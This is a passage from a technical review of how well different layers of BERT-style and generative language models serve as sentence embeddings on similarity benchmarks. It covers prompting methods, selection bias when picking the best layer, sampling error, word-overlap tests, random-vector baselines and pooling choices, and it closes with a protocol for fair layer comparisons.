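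Ulanovski and colleagues also applied the trained networks to seven other similarity datasets without further training. On STS 2012 to 2015, the Cayley version beat the best single layer in all four models, but these datasets overlap with STS-B, so they are not an independent test. On SICK-R, which is separate from STS-B, it beat the best single layer in two models and did worse in the other two. On BIOSSES, the set of biomedical sentence pairs, it scored 8 to 18 points below the best single layer in every model.

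The mixing experiments provide little evidence about which layers matter most. On classification tasks, accuracy barely changed when Ulanovski and colleagues randomly reassigned layers to nodes, and giving the network each layer's depth usually reduced accuracy. All of Gemma2-2B's layers contributed about equally, according to a method that estimates each node's influence. A network that treats layers almost interchangeably can benefit from having many noisy versions of a sentence, whether or not each version contains unique information.

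Training on labelled pairs also helped less than it does with BERT. Llama3-8B scored 65.3 on STS-B when trained with LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's weights, while BERT-base fine-tuned on the same training set scores about 85. Such a large gap suggests that the training set-up limited these scores as much as the contents of the layers did.

### Prompts and the layers near the top

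A prompt can improve the upper layers far more than mixing does. PromptEOL prompts the model to give the sentence's meaning in one word and uses the last token's vector to represent the sentence. This makes predicting the next token nearly the same task as representing the sentence, much as the templates did for BERT.

*Contrastive Prompting Enhances Sentence Embeddings in LLMs through Inference-Time Steering* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares three such prompts on Llama-2-7B, which has 32 blocks. Pretended CoT adds an instruction to think step by step, and Knowledge adds advice that a good summary captures the main subject and action. Averaging the token vectors of the plain sentence gives 42.10 on STS-B. The table shows the scores with each prompt and with the paper's proposed correction.

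| Prompt | Layer used | STS-B | STS-B with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptEOL | 27 | 71.66 | 78.71 |
| Pretended CoT | 27 | 78.95 | 80.39 |
| Knowledge | 31 | 80.34 | 80.80 |

The correction uses a second prompt, which asks for the irrelevant information in the sentence. At layer 5 or 7, it subtracts the second prompt's attention vector from the first's and rescales the result:

$$\hat v = \beta\,(v_{\text{normal}} - v_{\text{irrelevant}})$$

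The factor $\beta$ is 2 or 3, depending on the prompt. The remaining blocks then process the corrected vector. For example, for a sentence about the first named storm to develop in the Caribbean in December, the Knowledge prompt made "It" the most likely next token. After the correction, the most likely token was "Dec".

When Cheng and colleagues compared output layers for two prompts, both did best before the final layer, Pretended CoT at layer 27 and Knowledge at layer 31 (relative depths of 0.84 and 0.97). *ReverseEOL* (2026), which adds an embedding of the reversed text, found a similar pattern in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. With both PromptEOL and Pretended CoT, the last layer was always worse than some earlier layer, and the second-to-last layer was the best or very close to it. The last block may be where the model moves from a general summary to choosing a particular token,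 which can be a grammatical word such as "It".

Choosing the right layer matters less than using a prompt. In *DySem*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored 29.27 on STS-B by averaging the final-layer tokens of the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B. This nearly matches the 29.26 that Ulanovski and colleagues report for the final layer, so both groups probably tested the same version of the model. Without a prompt, the model's best layer scores 54.20, a gain of about 25 points. With PromptEOL, which also changes the pooling rule, the final layer scores 72.63, about 43 points above the same baseline.

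DySem, the method that Zheng and colleagues propose, does not use the hidden state of any single layer. A final hidden state is the sum of the input vector and everything the blocks have added to it:

$$h^{(L)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} a^{(l)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} f^{(l)}$$

Here $a^{(l)}$ is the output of the attention step in block $l$ and $f^{(l)}$ that of the feed-forward network. DySem keeps only the sum of the attention outputs at the last token of a prompt. It translates the sentence into several languages, finds the entries that are positive in every translation, and keeps up to 1,024 of those with the highest averages. To compare two sentences, it computes the cosine over the entries it kept for either one. These are the STS-B scores for four pretrained models, with the prompt translated as well:

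| Model | Average of tokens | PromptEOL | DySem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 42.66 | 71.72 | 80.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.90 | 72.74 | 81.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.84 | 76.44 | 78.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.86 | 73.41 | 81.26 |

Zheng and colleagues separately tested the parts that add up to the hidden state, using ten models and seven datasets. The attention outputs scored highest in 61 of the 70 model-dataset pairs, and the full hidden state scored highest in the other nine. Adding up attention outputs over several layers beat using one layer. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B, this raised the peak score from 76.43 to 80.09.

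They conclude that information about meaning is spread across the layers. The result fits that view, but as with mixtures of BERT layers, a sum can also score higher because the errors of its parts cancel. The comparison does show that the feed-forward outputs, which make up the rest of what the blocks add, usually lower the similarity score. The final layer of these models can therefore score low because of what the blocks have added to a useful signal, even when that signal is still present.

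## What a similarity benchmark cannot show about a layer

An earlier layer that scores higher than the final one on STS-B may represent sentence meaning better, but the gap can have other causes. The researchers may have picked the layer by its score on the same sentence pairs, the difference may be within sampling error, or the layer may respond to shared words more than to meaning. Another task or pooling rule may also reverse the order. In large generative models, the best layer beats the final one by 11 to 25 points, which is too much for chance or selection to explain. Even in those models, though, vectors that only count shared words can match or beat the better layer.

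### Picking the best of many layers

The highest score among a model's layers can never be lower than the final layer's score, because the final layer is one of the candidates:

$$\max_{0 \le l \le L} \rho_l \;\ge\; \rho_L$$

A table that compares a model's best-scoring layer with its final layer always shows a gain or a tie, even if all the layers are equally good.

Counting how often an earlier layer wins has the same weakness. If only chance separated the layers, the final one would come first in one case out of $L+1$. The four generative models that Ulanovski and colleagues tested have 25, 27, 33 and 37 sets of hidden states, and each model ran on eight datasets. Chance alone would put the final layer on top about

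$$8\left(\tfrac{1}{25}+\tfrac{1}{27}+\tfrac{1}{33}+\tfrac{1}{37}\right) \approx 1.1$$

times out of 32, and it came first once. The 31 wins for earlier layers are thus no evidence at all, and the case against the final layer rests on the size of the gaps. The same goes for the finding of Skean and colleagues that some intermediate layer beats the final one in nearly every task. For encoders, the calculation even speaks for the final layer. Batra and colleagues found it to be the best in 23.5% of their comparisons, while a layer picked at random from a 12-block model would be the best in about 8%.

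The remedy is to choose the layer on one set of pairs and score it on another. Rep and colleagues compared layers of ELECTRA's base discriminator. Layer 9 beat the final layer by 11.32 points on the test pairs, while layer 3, which scored best on the validation pairs, beat the final layer by about 8.4. The smaller figure is the fair estimate of what a user would gain, since a user must pick a layer without knowing the test scores.

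Layer 9 may still be the better layer, because choosing a layer by its score on validation pairs is also subject to chance. Layer 3's score fell almost seven points, from 82.15 on the validation pairs to 75.29 on the test pairs. The scores for BERT and ELECTRA's generator fell only three to four points, so part of layer 3's lead seems to have been specific to the validation pairs.

Ulanovski and colleagues do not state which data they used to choose the best layer. They apparently chose it separately for each dataset, probably using the scores they report, because Qwen3-8B's best and final layers have exactly the same score on STS 2012 but very different scores on STS-B. A single layer chosen in advance for all eight datasets would have had a smaller lead over the final layer.

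### Sampling error with 1,379 pairs

The STS-B test pairs are a sample, and another sample of the same kind would give each layer a slightly different score. The standard error measures this variation. For a Pearson correlation $r$ computed on $n$ pairs, it is roughly $(1-\rho^2)/\sqrt{n}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation that an unlimited supply of pairs would give. The standard error therefore depends on $\rho$, the quantity the researcher wants to estimate.

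Fisher's transformation removes this dependence. It uses a function whose slope is $1/(1-\rho^2)$:

$$f(r) = \operatorname{artanh}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

A small error in $r$ becomes an error in $f(r)$ that is larger by the slope. The factor $1-\rho^2$ cancels, and the standard error of $f(r)$ is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for any $\rho$. Statisticians usually replace $n$ by $n-3$, which is slightly more accurate. Spearman correlations vary a little more than Pearson correlations, and a common correction multiplies the variance by $1 + r^2/2$:

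$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1 + r^2/2}{n-3}}$$

For a Spearman correlation of 0.55 on 1,379 pairs, $f(r)$ is 0.618 and its standard error is $\sqrt{1.151/1376} = 0.029$. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 0.562 to 0.675. Converting both ends back with the hyperbolic tangent gives a range of 0.51 to 0.59, or about four points either way on the scale papers use.

Scores on small datasets are much less precise. BIOSSES has only 100 sentence pairs, so a score of 70 has a confidence interval from about 57 to 80. The formula for this interval treats the pairs as independent. If the same sentence occurs in several pairs, the true interval is wider.

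These intervals are too wide for comparing two layers. Suppose that one layer scores 55 and another 58. Their intervals, 51 to 59 and 54 to 62, overlap, and a reader might conclude that the difference means nothing. But both layers ran on the same pairs, and a sample that happens to be hard lowers both scores. If $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the standard errors of the two scores and $c$ is the correlation between their errors, then

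$$\operatorname{Var}(r_A - r_B) = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2c\,\sigma_A\sigma_B.$$

Here both standard errors are about two points. With $c = 0$, the 95% margin for the difference is 5.5 points, so the three-point gap could easily be chance. With $c = 0.9$, the margin shrinks to 1.8 points, and the gap is unlikely to be chance.

The value of $c$ depends on how similarly the two layers rank the pairs, so no general formula gives it. The paired bootstrap accounts for it automatically. The researcher draws 1,379 pairs at random from the test set, with replacement, keeping each pair's human score and its cosines at both layers. The researcher then computes the two Spearman correlations, subtracts one from the other, and repeats this about 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Drawing a separate sample for each layer would ignore the correlation between their errors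 and give the wide margin again. The procedure reuses existing cosines, so it needs no further passes through the network.

The same figures give a rough estimate of how much picking the best layer can inflate its score. Suppose twelve layers are equally good and $c$ is 0.9 between any two of them. The part of the error that differs between layers then has a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{0.1} = 0.63$ points. The largest of twelve such errors averages 1.63 standard deviations, so the top-scoring layer would beat the final layer by about one point on average through luck alone. Selection could therefore explain much of a reported gain of one or two points, but only a small part of the 25-point gap in Qwen3-8B.

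Narrowing the margin from 1.8 points to 1 would require about 4,300 pairs. The STS-B test set is too small, but the training set has 5,749 pairs, which an experiment on frozen layers does not need for training.

A bootstrap interval shows only how much a score might vary with the choice of sentence pairs, not with different annotators, another type of text, or another training run. Differences between training runs matter for embedding models, since Carlsson and colleagues saw scores vary by five points over ten runs of the same method.

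### Sentences that share words but not meaning

Most STS pairs with similar meanings also share words, so a layer can score well by responding to vocabulary. Rizwan and colleagues designed a test that separates the two. Each item has three sentences: an anchor $a$, a paraphrase $p$ in different words, and a distractor $d$ that reuses most of the anchor's words but has another meaning. A layer succeeds if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. With $\delta_l$ for the distance at layer $l$ and $D$ for the set of items, the success rate is

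$$\text{SR}_l = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(a,p,d)\in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\,\delta_l(a,p) < \min\{\delta_l(a,d),\ \delta_l(p,d)\}\,\big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The distance is Euclidean, but Rizwan and colleagues first scale every vector to length 1. It then equals $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos}$ and puts the pairs in the same order as cosine similarity. If the three distances came in random order, each would be the smallest equally often, and the success rate would be one third. A rate well below that means that the distractor systematically wins.

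The items come from two collections. CounterFact contains unfinished factual statements, and its distractors mention another person or thing. SugarCrepe++ contains image captions, and its distractors replace or swap an object, an attribute or a relation. The table shows three items, and its last two columns give the cosine between the anchor's word counts and those of each of the other two sentences, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

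| Anchor | Paraphrase | Distractor | Cosine with paraphrase | Cosine with distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building" | same fact, with the building as subject and "contains" as verb | same words, but "outside" for "inside" | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake" | same scene, with the cupcake first and "while holding" for "holds" | same words, but the spoon and the cupcake change roles | 0.79 | 1.00 |
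| "Justin Fleming was originally from" | same man, with "native to" for "originally from" | another man's name, and "is" for "was" | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Counting words fails on both caption items. In the second, the anchor and the distractor contain the same words. Llama and Gemma use word order only in attention, so the averaged vectors of these two sentences are identical at layer 0, and that layer cannot succeed. The CounterFact item is easier because the anchor and the paraphrase share a name, so counting words gives the right answer. Good results on CounterFact may therefore show only that a layer gives weight to names.

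Rizwan and colleagues tested the same Llama, Gemma and embedding models as on MTEB, using 5,000 CounterFact statements with 25 triplets each, and 4,752 captions. With averaged token vectors, the success rate of the generative models often dips in the middle layers, then recovers and levels off in the upper ones. Instruction tuning makes little difference up to about half depth, but after that the instruction-tuned models improve faster than the pretrained ones. On the SugarCrepe++ captions, failures remain common even in the top layers.

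The embedding models separate paraphrases from distractors almost perfectly on CounterFact, but not on SugarCrepe++. There they do best when the distractor changes the main object, and much worse when it changes only a colour, a size, a position or who does what to whom. Contrastive training on sentence meaning thus reduces the influence of shared words but does not remove it.

The generative models fail most often in the middle layers, where the input tokens are also hardest to recover with a probe. Shared words can therefore make two sentences' vectors similar even at a layer that no longer represents the words clearly. This may be because the anchor and the distractor differ in so few places that the network processes them almost identically, so their vectors stay close whatever the layer encodes.

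One can defend STS on the grounds that these items are deliberately extreme and that few ordinary texts have a near-copy with one word changed. Two captions about open and closed pizza boxes would also score fairly high on the STS scale, since they differ in a single detail. A layer can pass the triplet test while still rating such a pair as similar, as long as it places the paraphrase closer. The definitions of the STS scale also imply that the paraphrase should be closer. For Llama and Gemma, the triplet and STS results agree on depth, with weak middle layers and better late ones. The two might well disagree for BERT-base, where the first layers score best on STS, but Rizwan and colleagues did not test that model.

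Rizwan and colleagues' experiment on summaries shows that choosing a layer for its agreement with human ratings does little to prevent unrelated texts from scoring high because they share words. BERTScore rates a summary by matching its token vectors with those of a reference text. For the encoder DeBERTa-XLarge, it uses layer 40 by default, because scores from that layer agree best with human ratings of translations. For each of 500 news articles, the researchers had a language model write a text that reused the article's words but had nothing to do with its content. This text scored at least as high as the real summary on 64% of the articles. BERTScore is especially sensitive to shared words because it compares individual tokens, so the 64% figure does not carry over directly to sentence vectors.

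### Random vectors as a baseline

A simpler check is to run the benchmark on vectors that contain no meaning. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius applied the same weightings and corrections to their random token vectors as to BERT's. The next table shows the highest score each set of vectors reached on each dataset under any combination they tested. The BERT vectors are the average of layers 1 and 12.

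| Dataset | Random vectors, best | BERT, best | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS 2012 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 0.4 |
| STS 2013 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 3.2 |
| STS 2014 | 68.8 | 68.3 | −0.5 |
| STS 2015 | 74.8 | 76.9 | 2.1 |
| STS 2016 | 72.4 | 75.6 | 3.2 |
| STS-B | 70.4 | 71.2 | 0.8 |
| SICK-R | 60.4 | 66.3 | 5.9 |
| STR | 63.3 | 72.5 | 9.2 |

These figures are slightly too high, because each is the best of about two dozen results on the test pairs. When the same combination is used for all eight datasets, the best averages are 66.4 for the random vectors and 69.8 for BERT. BERT's lead on STS-B is smaller than the sampling error of either score. Its lead is clearest on SICK-R and STR, where pairs are rated for relatedness instead of similarity.

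A method can therefore score 70 on STS-B without representing meaning. The best single layers of the generative models score well below that, at 53 to 57. The comparison is not quite fair, since Ulanovski and colleagues did not weight tokens or correct the vectors, which might have raised the layers' scores too. Still, a gap between two uncorrected layers scoring in the forties and fifties could reflect how well each preserves the input words.

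Scores well above 70 are harder to explain by word overlap alone. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius also tested supervised SimCSE, which averaged 81.5 over the eight datasets, 15 points more than the best random vectors. The STS datasets therefore measure something beyond word overlap. The objection applies mainly to frozen layers used without prompts, which is the setup researchers have used for most layer curves.

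Outside similarity tasks, the random-vector baseline performs very differently from one dataset to another. When Stankevičius and Lukoševičius clustered news headlines by topic, random vectors reached an accuracy of 43.4 and BERT 86.8. On questions from a programming forum, random vectors reached 70.6 and BERT only 59.9. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius suggest that a few keywords are enough to sort such questions, and that BERT handles fragments of code badly. The baseline takes little compute, and researchers have to run it on each dataset because a result from one dataset is weak evidence about another.

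### Tasks that favour different layers

If one layer encoded meaning best, it should score highest on different tests of meaning. The table compares how scores vary by layer in Stankevičius and Lukoševičius's tests of BERT-base and in Rizwan and colleagues' tests of generative and embedding models.

| Task | BERT-base | Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 | Embedding models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | highest in the first layers | dip at mid-depth, peak near the top | flat or slow in the middle, steep rise near the top |
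| Clustering | high at both ends | uneven rise | uneven rise |
| Reranking | not tested | almost flat | almost flat |
| Retrieval | not tested | dip at mid-depth, peak near the top | flat or slow in the middle, steep rise near the top |

In the newer models, the best layers for similarity and retrieval are close to each other, which gives some support to choosing a layer for search by its STS score. Reranking gives almost no basis for choosing a layer because its curve is flat. This can mean that every layer contains what the task needs, or that shared words are enough to order the candidates, and a comparison with random vectors would help to tell these apart. The reranking curve also rests on only two datasets, one of news articles and one of questions about the Ubuntu operating system. Clustering is noisy because the standard algorithm assigns each text to exactly one cluster, so a small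 shift in the vectors can move many texts at once and make the curve jump between neighbouring layers.

The best layer can also differ between tasks of the same kind. In BERT-base, average classification performance is highest at layer 10, but when Stankevičius and Lukoševičius trained classifiers on SICK and STS-B pairs, the first layers did well. The early peak on similarity therefore has some cause besides the use of raw cosines, and the sentence pairs themselves seem to suit layers close to the input.

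A large gain on similarity can also come with little gain on other tasks. Supervised SimCSE scores 20 points higher on similarity than the average of BERT's layers 1 and 12, but less than three points higher on clustering (59.8 against 57.0). A researcher who compared the two only on similarity would greatly overestimate the difference between them.

The oddest disagreement between similarity datasets involves Qwen3-8B. Its final layer trails its best layer by 25 points on STS-B but ties with it on STS 2012, at 58.45. Ulanovski and colleagues tested the final layers of four models, and Qwen3-8B's scored lowest on every dataset except STS 2012. On that dataset it scored highest and also beat the best layers of the other three models, none of which exceeded 51.

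The paper does not explain this. The table may contain a mistake, but a trained weighted sum of Qwen3-8B's layers also does unusually well on STS 2012, scoring 52.03 compared with 33 to 47 for the other models. Something about the dataset may therefore suit this model. A researcher would have concluded from STS 2012 alone that the final layer of Qwen3-8B is its best, but from STS-B alone that it is nearly useless.

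Averaging over many tasks does not resolve such conflicts, because the average depends on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark includes. It also combines scores that are not directly comparable, such as Spearman correlation and clustering accuracy. The conflicts are a problem for the general claim that meaning resides at a certain depth, but not for someone who needs a layer for one purpose and can test it on that purpose.

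### What the human scores measure

To choose between a 3 and a 4 on the STS scale, annotators must decide which details are important, and people can reasonably disagree about that. In 2014, annotators agreed far less on forum posts than on image descriptions. The STS-B test set contains both kinds of text, so its human scores are more reliable for some pairs than for others.

Random disagreement lowers the scores of all layers but should not change their order. If individual annotators correlate at $q$ with each other, the reliability of the average of $k$ annotators is

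$$R = \frac{kq}{1+(k-1)q},$$

and the noise multiplies every model's Pearson correlation by $\sqrt{R}$. With five annotators and $q = 0.5$, $R$ is 0.83 and the factor is 0.91. Two layers that would score 60 and 50 against perfect ratings then score about 55 and 46. The better layer still wins, by a slightly smaller margin.

Systematic disagreement between annotators is harder to deal with. Suppose that two annotators consider a difference crucial and give a pair a 1, while three consider it trivial and give it a 4. The mean is 2.8, which matches neither group's score, and the median is 4. The organisers have used the mean in some years and the median in others. A layer that does well against such scores may be matching a compromise between two ideas of similarity.

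Mixing text types can distort the correlation. If people scored caption pairs higher than forum pairs on average, a layer could get a higher correlation by giving all caption pairs higher cosines, without ranking the pairs within either group any better. Computing the correlation separately for news, captions and forums would show whether this happened.

Conditional STS, a more recent variant, addresses the vagueness by naming the aspect to compare. "A chef is slicing onions in a hotel" and "A chef is grilling steak in a hotel" are alike in where the person works but different in what the person is cooking, and annotators rate the pair separately on each aspect. A frozen layer gives the pair the same cosine both times, so it cannot match both ratings unless the aspect is part of the input, for example in a prompt. On the usual STS scale, annotators decide for themselves how much each aspect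 counts. The highest-scoring layer is the one whose vectors weight the aspects most like the annotators did on average, and another layer may hold the same information but weight it differently.

STS scores still have some value despite these criticisms. People agree well on pairs at the two ends of the scale, and a layer that doesn't separate paraphrases from unrelated sentences is a poor source of embeddings however similarity is defined. The vagueness of "similarity" matters most for pairs in the middle of the scale, where small differences between good layers are likely to arise.

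### The effect of pooling

Scoring a layer requires choosing a pooling rule, and the best rule depends on the task. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius compared two rules at layer 12 of BERT-base, using their longest template, which has three masked words.

| Vectors averaged | Similarity | Clustering | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three masked words | 69.3 | 54.2 | 76.8 |
| All tokens | 62.3 | 55.0 | 79.9 |

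With the same sentence, network and layer, the masked words score seven points higher than the average of all tokens on similarity but three points lower on classification. Weighting tokens by their rarity and spreading each dimension's values evenly over a fixed range reverses the order on similarity. The average of all tokens then reached 71.6, while the masked words alone never exceeded 70.5. A paper that compares layers under one rule for turning tokens into a sentence vector therefore cannot show that the same layer would score highest under another.

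In generative models, the pooling method affects how scores change with depth. In the overlap test of Rizwan and colleagues, scores for averaged vectors dip at mid-depth, whereas scores for the last token's vector mostly stay level there or rise slowly. Averaging generally works better, most clearly on CounterFact. Rizwan and colleagues take this as a sign that a single token does not capture enough of the sentence's meaning. The items' endings may also be part of the reason. In their example, the anchor and the distractor both end in "from" and the paraphrase ends in "to", so the last token favours the distractor. On SugarCrepe++, whose captions usually end in a full stop, the last token more often matches the average.

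The last token's vector is also more sensitive to the prompt than the averaged vector. Rizwan and colleagues ran the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B on CounterFact with several different instructions and measured how similar the resulting layer curves were, with 1 as the maximum. The similarity was 0.993 for averaged vectors and 0.78 for the last token, with most of the variation in the upper half of the network. With last-token pooling, a ranking of the upper layers can therefore depend partly on the wording of the instruction.

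### A protocol for comparing layers

1. Fix the pooling rule, the prompt and any weighting or correction in advance, or treat each combination as a further candidate alongside the layers.
2. Choose the layer on separate pairs. For frozen models, the STS-B training pairs are available for this.
3. Score the chosen layer and the final layer once on the test pairs, and report a paired bootstrap interval for the difference.
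4. Run layer 0 and random token vectors through the same pooling and corrections, so that readers can see how much of the score comes from shared words.
5. Add a test in which shared words point to the wrong answer, such as SugarCrepe++.
6. Repeat the comparison on a dataset that has no pairs in common with STS-B, such as SICK-R, and on the task for which the embeddings are meant. Report each result separately.
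7. Publish the whole layer curve. A broad plateau around the chosen layer is better evidence than a single high point between two low ones.
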